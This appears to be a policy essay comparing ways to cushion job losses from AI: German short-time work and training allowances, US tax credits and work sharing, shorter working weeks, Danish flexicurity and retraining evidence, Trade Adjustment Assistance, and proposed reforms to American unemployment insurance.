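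Germany has used short-time work on a much larger scale. About 1.5 million people were on Kurzarbeit at the peak in 2009, and about 6 million in April 2020. Both times the government made it easier to qualify and took over more of the employers' costs, and in 2020 it also raised the allowance. *Kurzarbeitergeld Sonderregelung im Zuge der Corona Epidemie* (2020), a leaflet from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, lists the higher rates for people who had lost at least half their pay, which rose to 70 percent of the lost net pay and then, from the seventh month, to 80 percent, with 7 points more for parents. From the seventh month, the designer would have taken home €2,470, or 91 percent of normal take-home pay.

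Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026), in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern*, judge that Kurzarbeit kept employment stable in the short run in both crises and prevented a steep rise in unemployment. They work at the IAB, the employment agency's research institute, and criticise how the government now uses the scheme, so their assessment is not partisan.

However, Kurzarbeit was only part of the reason German employers cut so few jobs in 2009, when output fell even further than in the United States. Burda and Hunt (2011), in *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?*, attributed about 40 percent of the job losses that were expected but did not happen to cautious hiring during the preceding boom, which left firms with fewer people to dismiss. They attributed perhaps another 20 percent to wage restraint. Working-time accounts also helped because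 firms could let staff use up banked hours, which Burda and Hunt think partly replaced Kurzarbeit. A country without these accounts, or one whose firms had hired freely, could not count on the same result.

Most firms that use Kurzarbeit stop well before the limit. Fitzenberger and colleagues find that only about 6 percent of the firms that used it between 2009 and 2018 drew it for the maximum period. Firms' employment fell by about 5 percentage points while they drew the allowance, and those that stopped before the limit made up the loss within a year. This recovery does not prove that the scheme worked, because firms whose orders came back quickly were also able to stop early. It does suggest that most users had the kind of problem the scheme was designed for.

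### A version for technological change

Ordinary Kurzarbeit is meant for firms that expect the same work to come back. In 2019 IG Metall proposed a version for firms where it would not. Its examples in *That’s why we need the Transformation Short-Time Work Allowance* (2019) came from the car industry, where Volkswagen was moving to electric cars and planned to cut thousands of jobs, and the supplier Bosch was canceling shifts at plants that depended on diesel.

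Under the proposal, a firm that lost work during a restructuring would put its staff on short time and train them during the hours they weren't working. Management and the works council would choose the training together, and the employment agency would pay the allowance from its own budget. The employees would then move into new roles at the firm. The union argued that this would be better, socially and economically, than sending them into unemployment. But the plan requires the employer to know which skills it will need when the training ends. A carmaker building a battery plant can specify those skills fairly exactly, while an insurer introducing AI may not know which jobs will be left in two years.

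Germany introduced a related benefit, the Qualifizierungsgeld (training allowance), on April 1, 2024. The bill was meant to prevent unemployment from structural change by keeping skilled people in their firms and training them for new tasks. Employees on a course get 60 percent of the net pay lost through training, or 67 percent if they have a child, as in Kurzarbeit. The designer would get about €1,620 a month for full-time training. Unlike Kurzarbeit, the benefit does not depend on a shortage of work, so people can receive it even when their firm is busy.

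The allowance has strict conditions. Structural change must create a need for new skills among at least 20 percent of the staff, or 10 percent in workplaces with fewer than 250 employees. The course must last more than 120 hours and lead to a lasting job with the same employer. The employer must pay for it, and an agreement with the works council or the union must cover it. In the BDA's *FAQ zur Weiterbildungsförderung* (2024), a guide from the national employers' confederation, the first question on the allowance is how an employer shows the agency that structural change has created the need.

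The 20 percent rule suits a car plant better than an office. If AI transforms the work of a 60-person legal department in a workplace of 1,000, only 6 percent of the staff are affected and nobody qualifies. If AI changed many office jobs at once, the workplace would easily meet the threshold, but the employer might then have fewer new roles for the people it trained.

It is still unclear how many people use the Qualifizierungsgeld, Germany's training allowance, or whether it saves jobs. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* reports 67,200 entries into subsidized training for employees in the year to September 2025, up 19 percent, but that total does not show how many received the allowance. Small firms often find other subsidies more attractive, because the agency pays the full course fees for workplaces with fewer than 50 employees. By comparison, an average of about 300,000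 people, or 0.9 percent of employees, were on Kurzarbeit in 2025, and few people on Kurzarbeit use the time to train.

In April 2026, members of parliament for the opposition AfD party questioned the government about the allowance in *Arbeits- und sozialpolitische Maßnahmen des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales* (Springer, Schielke-Ziesing and colleagues, 2026). They asked how many firms had applied, how many dismissals the allowance had prevented, how much of the training would have happened anyway, and when an evaluation would appear. Until there are answers, the allowance is a sensible idea without evidence behind it. The Italian and Swiss studies can't provide that evidence, because they covered firms waiting for old work to return.

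### Tax credits for keeping staff

Few American firms have a works council, and the United States has no national short-time scheme like Germany's, so American proposals tend to pay employers through the tax system. Anthropic suggests multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. It proposes the credits for an economy with about 5 percent unemployment, where jobs are changing quickly but the overall numbers still look normal. The credits would have the same aim as the Qualifizierungsgeld, but they would not require a course or pay workers directly.

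Anthropic acknowledges that the credits could prop up unproductive firms and that they invite fraud and noncompliance. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock would do harm in a lasting one because they tie income more closely to employment.

During the pandemic, the United States' Employee Retention Credit refunded employers part of the wages of staff they kept on, covering 70 percent of up to $10,000 per employee per quarter in 2021. The Internal Revenue Service received so many doubtful claims that it stopped processing new claims in September 2023. A credit for redeployment would be harder to police, because an inspector would have to decide whether a claims handler who now checks an AI system's output has a substantially different role or the same one with new software.

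Even when firms claim it honestly, such a credit can cost a lot for each job it saves. Suppose an insurer with 400 claims handlers adopts AI and would have found new roles for 300 of them anyway. A credit of $5,000 per worker persuades it to keep 350. The government pays $1.75 million to save 50 jobs, or $35,000 per job. Paying only for workers above the expected 300 would be far cheaper, but nobody outside the firm knows that number, and the firm would gain by understating it.

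### Work sharing in the United States

A little over half of American states run a small form of short-time work, officially called short-time compensation but usually known as work sharing. California started the first program in 1978. Workers whose hours are cut receive the same percentage of their normal unemployment benefit. For example, a worker who earns $1,000 a week and would get $400 a week if laid off receives $800 in wages and $80 in benefits after a 20 percent cut in hours. Federal law limits the programs to cuts of between 10 and 60 percent.

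The $80 replaces 40 percent of the lost gross pay, so the worker ends the week with $880. Under work sharing, each of five workers loses $120. If the employer saved the same number of hours through a layoff, one of the five would drop to $400 a week and the other four would lose nothing.

Very few American employers use short-time work. In 2020 the federal government temporarily paid the full cost of the benefits in states with programs, yet only a few hundred thousand people received them while more than 20 million were on ordinary unemployment insurance. Many employers have never heard of the programs. To take part, employers must file a plan with the state, and their unemployment insurance contributions can rise afterwards just as they would after layoffs. Since American firms can usually dismiss people quickly and cheaply, the paperwork often puts them off. A national program for job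 loss from AI would have to change these incentives as well as raise the benefit.

### Shorter working weeks

A permanent cut in hours would share out the time AI saves. Anthropic thinks AI may eventually lead to people working far less, and some politicians want to start reducing hours now. In 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to cut the standard American week from 40 hours to 32 over four years without loss of pay, arguing that workers should share in the gains from AI and automation.

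If a firm cuts the working week from 40 hours to 32 at full pay, output per hour has to rise by 25 percent to keep the cost of each unit of output the same. If AI raises output per hour by that much in a firm of 100 people, the firm can either keep everyone on a 32-hour week at full pay or dismiss 20 people and keep the rest on 40 hours. Output is the same either way, but dismissing 20 people cuts the payroll by a fifth. A firm that chose the shorter week would have no lower costs than before and would have to compete with rivals that had cut theirs. A shorter week in a competitive industry is therefore likely to need a law or collective agreement that binds all the firms.

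In 2022, 61 British organizations tried a four-day week on full pay for six months, and 56 continued with it afterwards. This is encouraging, but the organizations had volunteered, presumably because they expected it to suit them, and most were not facing competitors that had just cut their staff. Such trials therefore can't show whether shorter hours would work for firms in general, or for those facing such competitors.

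France's experience suggests that compulsory cuts in working hours can reduce employment. In 1982 the government shortened the standard week from 40 hours to 39, and most employees kept their full monthly pay. This raised the cost of an hour's work by about 2.6 percent with no matching rise in output. Crépon and Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, compared people who had been working 40 hours with people who were already working slightly less. Those on 40 hours were more likely to lose their jobs over the following year, and the estimated loss of employment was between 2 and 4 percent. Shortening the week only after measured productivity gains from AI would avoid this problem in the industries where the gains occur. But a single national limit would also apply to nursing homes and restaurants, where AI may not yet have saved any time.

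## The case for flexicurity

Flexicurity leaves firms free to dismiss workers, which supporters argue makes them more willing to hire. It suits permanent job losses better than Kurzarbeit, the German short-time work scheme that pays firms to keep staff, because nobody has to show that the old work will return. But it depends on people finding new work, and Denmark's good record on this is not entirely due to flexicurity.

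### The Danish system in 2026

Danish employers' freedom to dismiss goes back to 1899, when a dispute of more than 100 days ended in a national bargain. Employers accepted workers' right to organize, and unions accepted employers' right to manage (Kreiner and Svarer, *Danish Flexicurity*, 2022). Denmark ranks 29th of 36 rich countries for the strictness of its employment protection, and the United States ranks last. Danish law still gives salaried staff between one and six months' notice, depending on length of service, so an accountant with ten years at a firm has six months on full pay to look for work. Manual workers' notice depends on their collective agreement and is often much shorter.

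Danish unemployment insurance is voluntary. Employees join a fund (an a-kasse), often one linked to a union, and the government subsidizes it heavily. Those who don't join generally get no unemployment benefit, according to Øresunddirekt's *Danish unemployment insurance funds* (2026). Krifa's *Usikre tider får danskerne til at storme ind i a-kasserne*, a release from one of the funds, puts membership at a record 2.28 million employees, after almost 21,000 joined in the second half of 2025. To claim, a full-time member needs a year's membership and earnings of at least DKK 286,632 over three years. New graduates can claim without having worked, at a lower rate.

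The benefit is 90 percent of former pay, after deducting an 8 percent payroll tax from that pay, up to a cap. The 2026 figures are in the employment ministry's guide to the rates, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Vejledning om satser mv. på arbejdsløshedsforsikringens område 2026* (2025). The cap is DKK 22,041 a month (about €2,950), and anyone who earned more than about DKK 26,620 a month reaches it. For the first three months, the cap is DKK 26,198 for people with four unbroken years in an unemployment fund and a long work record, according to Min A-kasse's *Dagpengesatser 2025* (2026).

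| Monthly pay before the layoff (DKK) | Benefit as a share of gross pay, first three months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 26,620 | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| 35,000 | 75 percent | 63 percent |
| 50,000 | 52 percent | 44 percent |
| 80,000 | 33 percent | 28 percent |

The shares are somewhat higher after tax, but an engineer on DKK 80,000 still gets a smaller share of former pay than many Americans do. The generosity Denmark is known for applies mainly to people on modest wages. Many Danish unions arrange top-up policies for their better-paid members. Selling to a whole membership probably avoids some of the adverse selection that Hendren found in the American market.

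Benefits last two years within a three-year period. Each hour of work during a claim extends the benefit by two hours, up to a total of three years. After that, people have to rely on means-tested social assistance.

In return, recipients have to look for work. Akademikernes A-kasse's *Unemployment insurance and working abroad*, from a fund for graduates, tells members to make one or two applications a week and be ready to start a full-time job within a day. STAR's *IT-Nyhedsbrev til jobcentre & a-kasser* (2026), a newsletter from the national labor market agency, describes the interview rules that took effect on July 1, 2026. The fund must interview each member at least twice in the first three months, starting with a meeting in person. The municipality then takes over and must hold at least two more by the sixth month. By then, the person must also have started a program, such as a course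 or a work placement. Funds and municipalities can each exempt up to a quarter of people whom they expect to find work on their own.

According to STAR's *Sanktionsmuligheder* (2024), anyone who refuses or drops out of a program without good reason loses three weeks of benefits, and after a second offense must work 300 hours to qualify again. About 12 percent of unemployed people received a sanction at some point in 2021.

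### Why high benefits were not enough

Danish employers could easily dismiss workers, and unemployment benefits were high, long before Denmark had low unemployment. Until the 1990s, benefits lasted two and a half years, and anyone who joined a program at the end qualified for another two and a half, so benefits rarely ran out. Unemployment averaged more than 10 percent between 1980 and 1994 and reached 14 percent in 1993. In a survey from the early 1990s, 40 percent of people on unemployment benefits were not looking for work or not ready to take it.

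In 1994 Denmark made support for unemployed people conditional on searching for work and taking part in labor market programs. Before the reform, one unemployed person in six took part in a program in a given year. In the 2010s more than half did. Parliament also limited benefits to four years around 2000 and later to two. Unemployment averaged 4.4 percent from 2006 to 2020.

Kreiner and Svarer give most of the credit to the compulsory programs. They start from the fact that officials can't see who wants a job. Suppose the benefit is DKK 22,000 a month and social assistance is 12,000. Someone who doesn't want to work would take the extra 10,000 if nothing were required in return, but might not give up 25 hours a week for it. Someone who has just lost a job they wanted will accept the 25 hours, because the alternative is living on 12,000. The requirement separates the two groups even if the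 activity is useless, so the government can pay high benefits to the people they are meant for. It also gives people a reason to find a job before the program begins. The drawback is that people who want a job have less time to search while they are in a program, which economists call the lock-in effect.

The best evidence comes from trials that the Danish government has run since 2005. In the first, during the winter of 2005–06, two counties assigned newly unemployed people to groups by birth date. People born on the first to the 15th of the month got early job-search courses, frequent meetings with a caseworker and, after 18 weeks, at least three months in a full-time program. People born later in the month got the usual service. After ten weeks, about half of the first group were still unemployed, compared with about 60 percent of the second. By week 20, the intensive service had cut the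 number still unemployed by 30 percent. The government's net gain was about DKK 15,000 per person. Much of the effect came from people leaving unemployment as the full-time program approached.

A second trial, in 2008, tested the parts separately. Individual meetings with a caseworker improved public finances more than group meetings or an earlier start to programs did. Later trials with people on long-term social assistance or sick leave had weaker results, which often did not clearly justify the programs.

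These trials took place when jobs were plentiful, and some of the people who went back to work sooner may have taken jobs that others would have got. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier et al., 2018) found that people outside the program in the two trial counties took longer to find work than before. Its model implies that a national version would have done more harm than good, even though the trial looked like a clear success for participants. This is the most worrying finding in the Danish research for a wave of job losses from AI, when many people would be competing for fewer openings.

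Denmark is now cutting back on caseworker interviews, the service that did best in the trials. The reform agreement reached in April, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025), objects that caseworkers spend as long documenting interviews as holding them, and aims to save DKK 2.7 billion a year. It reduces the compulsory interviews in the first six months from six to four. Aarhus Kommune, the city government, is cutting its spending on programs for people on unemployment benefits by 14 percent in 2026 and 30 percent by 2030. Letting caseworkers exempt people who will manage alone is sensible, but part of the old system's effect came from requiring interviews of nearly everyone.

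### What Denmark spends, and on whom

Denmark is the biggest spender on active labor market policy, but more than half of that spending in 2022 went to programs that mainly serve people with disabilities or poor health. OECD's *Employment services* puts Denmark's total at about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2023, against an average of 0.41 percent across member countries. JILPT's *Public expenditure on labour market programmes as a percentage of GDP* (2026), a table from a Japanese research institute, shows that sheltered and supported employment and rehabilitation accounted for 0.88 of Denmark's 1.51 percent in 2022. Without that item, Denmark spent 0.63 percent of GDP on active programs, compared with 0.77 percent in Sweden, 0.76 percent in France, 0.51 percent in Germany and 0.06 percent in the United States.

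Denmark had fewer unemployed people than France, so it probably spent more on each. Still, the help it offers a healthy laid-off worker is within the range of what other European governments provide. Denmark spent only 0.23 percent of GDP on training, a smaller share than France or Finland, and another 0.64 percent on income support, mostly unemployment benefits.

### How displaced workers fare in Denmark and elsewhere

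Unemployment can be low even where people who lose good jobs don't recover. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2022), Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues applied one method to the employment records of seven European countries. They followed workers aged 50 or under who lost their jobs in mass layoffs at workplaces with 50 or more employees, and matched each with a similar worker, as Schmieder and colleagues did in Germany. Most of the layoffs happened between the 1990s and the 2010s. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

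| Country | Annual earnings after one year | Annual earnings after five years | Chance of having any work after five years | Daily wage of those in work after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
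| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

Displaced workers in Denmark lose about a third as much in earnings as those in Spain, and half as much as those in Austria. Losses in Germany, the home of Kurzarbeit, are close to Austria's. The gap with southern Europe comes mainly from people who do not return to work. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, 15 to 25 percent of workers displaced in 2010 still had no job five years later. In each of the seven countries, moves to lower-paying employers account for at least a third of the fall in wages, and in Denmark they account for 44 percent.

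Easy dismissal doesn't seem to protect people. Sweden and France have stricter rules than Denmark, and displaced workers there lose about the same. But Danes lose their jobs more often. In an average year, about 2.8 percent of Danish workers lost a job in the kind of mass layoff the researchers counted, compared with 1.3 percent in Sweden and 0.7 percent in France. The years covered differ, but on these figures a Dane is more than twice as likely as a Swede to suffer a loss of about the same size. If easy dismissal leads firms to hire more freely, some of the extra turnover is needed to give people a better chance of finding work, though the Swedish figures suggest that less turnover would be enough.

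A strong economy doesn't fully explain the Danish results either. The data run from 1983 to 2017, which includes years of mass unemployment, and Bertheau and colleagues found a marked change in losses over time only in Italy. Unemployment more than halved after the 1994 reform, but people who lost established jobs seem to have fared about as well before it as after, which counts against giving the reform all the credit. The reform may have mainly affected people who had not been looking for work, and long-serving employees who lose their jobs are rarely in that group.

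The researchers also compared countries and years with different policies. Where governments spent a larger share of their labor market budget on active programs, displaced workers lost less, and spending on training accounted for most of the link. The generosity of benefits did not predict losses. This is only a correlation, and governments can afford to spend more on training when fewer people need benefits. Denmark's high wage floors may matter too, because they limit how far pay can fall in the next job.

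Flexicurity alone did not keep employment up when demand collapsed. Danish employment fell steeply in the Great Recession and recovered only gradually, according to IZA World of Labor. In the pandemic the government paid firms to keep their staff, as Germany did, and employment fell much less.

### Does the safety net keep people out of work?

In 2010 the Danish parliament halved the maximum period for unemployment benefits from four years to two. Kreiner and Svarer interpret Danish research on such cuts as showing a modest gain in employment. The cut changed less for low earners than it appears to, because they can still get social assistance and housing benefit when unemployment benefits run out. A single person who earned two thirds of the average wage gets 83 percent of former net pay on unemployment benefits and up to 67 percent afterwards. The equivalent figures in the United States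 are 57 and 8 percent.

A professional with savings or a working spouse may get nothing when the two years end, because social assistance is means-tested. Tens of thousands of people ran out of benefits in 2013, many more than the government had forecast. The shorter period raised employment somewhat, but it also cut off people who could not find work in a weak labor market. A later reform introduced the rule that work during a claim extends it.

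The cap on benefits limits moral hazard in the same uneven way. Someone who used to earn DKK 80,000 a month has a strong incentive to return to work quickly, so benefits are unlikely to discourage well-paid office workers from taking a new job. But the system also gives these workers the least security, and they could be a large share of those displaced by AI. A country that wanted flexicurity for professional workers would have to raise the cap, and the Danish evidence does not show how they would respond to higher benefits.

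### Which kinds of retraining work

Collective agreements keep Danish wages fairly equal. Only 8 percent of full-time employees earn less than two thirds of the median, compared with 24 percent in the United States. This protects people from badly paid jobs, but employers won't hire anyone whose work is worth less than the agreed minimum wage. When young Danes turn 18 and adult rates apply, their hourly pay jumps by 40 percent and a third of those in work lose their jobs. A displaced Dane whose skills have lost their value often can't take a lower-paid job, as someone with wage insurance could, and has to learn new skills, so flexicurity depends on retraining.

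American evidence on this comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for training as well as wage insurance. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, followed about 300,000 workers whose petitions went to different government investigators. Some investigators were much more lenient than others, so similar groups from the same industry could have different chances of getting help.

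Trainees gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. But the yearly advantage shrank throughout and was gone by the tenth year. Hyman found this decline only in states with short courses, and suggests that the skills went out of date. Training was worth more in the hardest-hit areas, where it made people 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labor market.

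Training and the benefits paid alongside it cost roughly $25,000 a year per person, usually for two years, and Hyman estimates an annual return of zero to 9 percent on all the costs. An earlier evaluation of TAA found little benefit, but it followed people for only four years, and its trainees returned to the job market during the Great Recession. Because retraining takes so long, the state of the economy when it ends can matter more than the course itself.

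Longer courses have done better in Denmark. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato studied people whose work accidents had left them less able to do physical jobs. The workers' earlier vocational training determined whether they could go straight into a degree, so the researchers could compare those who had the option with those who didn't. Degrees moved injured workers off disability benefits and into full-time jobs, and those who took them ended up earning about a quarter more than before the accident. Most chose subjects that built on their trade, as a carpenter might by training to manage building projects. The public subsidy paid for itself several times over.

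Sectoral training has the strongest American evidence for low-wage workers. These programs prepare people for particular jobs in one industry, usually with its employers involved. They screen applicants, teach skills that lead to a recognized certificate and help with finding work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials and found that the programs raised earnings by at least a tenth, and by around a third in the best cases, mostly by getting people into better-paid jobs. These results apply to applicants who passed the screening, so they may not hold for all low-wage workers.

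So retraining works when it is long enough to have a lasting effect or aimed at a job that employers are trying to fill, and when it builds on what the person already knows. Short general courses do much less. But neither the injured Danes nor the American trainees were much like a laid-off financial analyst. The Danes moved from manual work into office work, and the Americans started on low pay. An analyst already has a degree, would give up more income by studying and, unlike the carpenter, would be trying to leave the kind of work AI is taking over, with no guarantee of a job afterwards.

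Denmark has made it somewhat easier to take a full vocational course. Unemployed people can train for listed occupations while receiving 110 percent of the normal maximum benefit, or DKK 24,245 a month. The 2025 agreement extended the list to cover 35 percent of activity in vocational education. This would help a retail manager who wants to become an electrician, but most professionals would still face a large drop in income.

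### Versions for professional workers

Sweden's job security councils are closer to what office workers would need. Employers and unions have run them since the 1970s, under collective agreements that make firms pay a small percentage of their payroll. The largest council for private-sector salaried staff, TRR, gives people a personal adviser as soon as they are under notice, and can top up state benefits for some older and better-paid workers. More than 85 percent of displaced Swedes found new work within a year, according to the OECD's *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015). But many had skills that employers wanted anyway, so it is hard to say how much the councils add.

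Since autumn 2022 Sweden has also paid adults to study before they lose their jobs. People aged 27 to 62 who have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years can study full-time for up to 44 weeks on up to 80 percent of their pay, subject to a cap, and collective agreements add more for higher earners. The unions won this in a deal that also loosened the rules on dismissal, so Sweden has moved some way towards the Danish bargain. The student finance agency soon received more applications than it could process. The support is well suited to jobs threatened by AI, because a translator, for example, can start a course while still in work. But 44 weeks is much shorter than the Danish degrees, and only people with long work records qualify. Sweden has also made some of the steepest cuts of any rich country to training for the unemployed, according to *Time to activate labour market policies*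 (2025), a brief from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD.

Singapore had no unemployment benefit for decades, on the view that it would weaken the incentive to work. In April 2025 it began paying people who had lost a job involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months, falling from S$1,500 in the first month to S$750 in each of the last three. Recipients have to complete job-search or training tasks each month. Only people who had earned S$5,000 a month or less can claim, which excludes most senior professionals. Those over 40 can get more by taking a full-time course, with an allowance of half their former pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. Singapore has adopted the Danish duties but pays much lower benefits, and it spends more on people who retrain than on those who only look for work.

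*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes giving American unions a role like that of the Danish funds. Unions and other certified worker organizations would run "worker choice" funds alongside the state systems, paying benefits, matching people with jobs and arranging training. Payroll contributions from employers and workers would go to the fund each worker chose, and the federal government would add a subsidy. The proposal also calls for broader reforms to unemployment insurance. It has a political aim too, because contact with a fund would give unions a way to recruit. American union membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce to about a tenth, compared with 66 percent in Denmark. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing the arguments for and against.

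Union funds could know an industry's employers better than a state office does. But American unions have few members in the offices most exposed to AI, so they would have to build that knowledge first. The proposal would let people choose a fund when they lose their job. If those who expected to be out of work longest chose the union funds, those funds would need more money per person than the states, and the transfers would have to account for that. Some unions might also hesitate to stop a member's benefits for turning down a job, which someone must be willing to do for the Danish system to work.

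Denmark is about to produce some evidence on this through two three-year trials under its 2025 agreement. In one, some unemployed people will stay with their unemployment insurance fund for the first four months instead of three. In the other, people will choose between their fund, the municipality and a private provider. The government has promised to measure how many people find work.

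## The case for better unemployment insurance instead of a scheme for AI

Danish unemployment funds pay the same benefit whatever the cause of the job loss. Several American proposals would instead set up help specifically for people displaced by AI. Some economists think this is a mistake and would rather repair ordinary unemployment insurance (UI), which already covers layoffs of every kind.

*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist's essay in the online magazine The Argument, favors better unemployment insurance over a scheme for AI partly because experts are bad at predicting the effects of technology. About a decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had responded by subsidizing radiologists, it would have spent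 the money on people who didn't need it.

A program could avoid that mistake by paying people only after they lose their jobs. But someone would then have to decide which of them lost their jobs because of AI.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Suppose a translation agency with 60 employees dismisses 20 of them. The agency may have bought software that drafts translations, its customers may have started using such software themselves, or a rival that adopted AI earlier may have undercut its prices. The owner may be cutting staff to pay for an AI system that doesn't work yet, or the agency may simply have lost a government contract. The agency's records would show software doing the dismissed workers' jobs only in the first case. A program limited to direct replacement would turn away people whom AI had harmed just as badly, while a broader one would have to investigate customers and competitors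 too.

Some people harmed by AI were never laid off, so there is no layoff to investigate. If an employer stops hiring graduates because of AI, nobody can say which graduates would have got the jobs.

The employer knows most about why it cut staff, but it may have reasons to mislead. Blaming AI can make a company look modern to investors, while admitting that it hired too many people makes it look badly run. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from a Washington research group, notes that employers are blaming AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports them. Sympathetic managers would do so more often if it gave dismissed workers an extra six months of benefits, and less often if it also raised the company's taxes.

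Even good investigators would approve many ineligible people while AI caused only a small share of layoffs. Suppose AI caused 100 of every 1,000 layoffs and investigators judged 85 percent of cases correctly. They would approve 85 of the 100 people displaced by AI and 135 of the other 900, so most people receiving help would have lost their jobs for some other reason. If AI caused half of all layoffs, 85 percent of the people approved would be eligible, but the test would exclude far fewer people and so save much less money.

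Excluding workers who lose their jobs for other reasons is also hard to justify, because Davis and von Wachter found large, lasting earnings losses after mass layoffs of every kind.

### The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

TAA is the closest American precedent for a scheme tied to one cause. A group of workers, their union or their employer filed a petition for a particular workplace. Labor Department investigators had to decide whether imports or a move of production abroad had been an important cause of the job losses, though not necessarily the largest one. If the department certified the workplace, each worker then applied to the state for benefits.

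A furniture factory might have bought automatic saws in the same year that it lost orders to Chinese suppliers. Investigators could check import statistics and ask the factory's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers, but they still had to judge how much trade had contributed to the layoffs. The department certified 60.6 percent of petitions, and Hyman's study showed that the decision depended partly on which investigator handled the case. Investigators in a program for AI job losses would have less evidence, because no customs office records work that moves from a person to software.

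The essay in The Argument objects to creating "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," and TAA served coders badly. In the early 2000s the Labor Department rejected petitions from programmers whose jobs had moved abroad, because the law covered firms that produced "articles" and the department counted software as an article only if it came on something physical, such as a disk. It changed this policy in 2006, after workers sued. Congress extended the program to service industries in 2009 but let that extension lapse more than once, most recently in 2021. A law written around today's AI could go out of date in the same way.

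TAA also reached few people. In 2021 it spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, puts new claims for ordinary unemployment benefits at about 211,000 a week in 2026. TAA served about a tenth as many people in all of 2021 as now file for unemployment benefits in a week.

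The program stopped taking new workers in July 2022, when its authorization ran out, although imports were still displacing people. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026) lists eligibility rules, resources and the need for reauthorization among the problems with a stand-alone AI program. The law behind regular UI has no expiry date.

TAA did help many of the people who got in. Its training raised earnings for several years, and its wage insurance got people back to work sooner. These results are a good reason to offer such benefits more widely, but they don't justify the test that decided who could get them. Jacob Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Equitable Growth, 2026) concludes that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers make their own choices. Testing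 why people lost their jobs makes it harder to provide help quickly and at the right scale.

### What is wrong with unemployment insurance now

Unemployment insurance pays regardless of what eliminated the job, but it reaches far fewer people than it should. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. This figure overstates how many missed out on money they were owed, because it includes people who had quit, many of whom would have received nothing. Still, Equitable Growth reports that in 2026 claims have not risen along with unemployment, and that researchers attribute this to differences between state rules. Some people misunderstand the rules, and others give up on the application. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) therefore recommends that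 governments close this gap as part of preparing for AI.

Benefits for people who do claim vary widely by state. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. According to Equitable Growth, Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. Every state requires a sufficient record of earnings, generally over 12 months, which rules out many new graduates. Freelancers usually don't qualify either, because no employer pays contributions for them.

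The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards dates the financial decline of unemployment insurance to the 1970s. The federal unemployment tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, a limit that has not changed since 1983, and Florida uses the same limit for its own tax. Florida's top rate is 5.4 percent, so an employer there pays at most $378 a year in state tax for each worker, however many people it has dismissed. This cap weakens experience rating, which raises an employer's tax rate when more of its former workers claim benefits. Experience rating still gives employers a reason to contest claims, which is one way the system discourages people from applying.

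Unemployment insurance (UI) had to expand quickly during the pandemic. New claims jumped to 6.6 million in a week, compared with a previous record of 695,000 in October 1982. Congress had to create three emergency programs, one for people whom UI excluded, one for extra weeks of benefits and one for higher payments. Many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage increase for each person, so Congress added a flat $600 a week. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

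Congress has improvised in this way nine times, even though a permanent program, Extended Benefits, has existed since 1970. The program adds 13 to 20 weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment passes a set level, called a trigger. One trigger uses the share of the labor force drawing benefits, so it is less likely to take effect in states where few people claim. It also requires that share to be at least 20 percent higher than in the same season of each of the previous two years. A state where unemployment stays high for three years can therefore lose the extra weeks while people still need them.

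### What the 2026 bill would change

Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, 2026. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the act as preparation for AI, but most of its provisions would help people who lose their jobs for any reason. The draft text, *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), gives states until January 2028 to meet the new standards.

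| Rule | Most states or typical practice now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum duration in normal times | 26 weeks, but 12 in some states | At least 26 weeks in every state |
| Weekly benefit | Typically 30 to 40 percent of former pay | 75 percent of average weekly pay in the person's best recent quarter, up to the state's cap |
| Cap on the weekly benefit | Each state chooses | At least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage |
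| People looking for part-time work | Rules vary | Eligible if they want at least 20 hours a week, or half their old hours if that is less |
| Part-time earnings while claiming | Rules vary | Earnings up to a third of the benefit don't reduce it |
| People without a recent work record | Usually nothing | A federal jobseeker's allowance |

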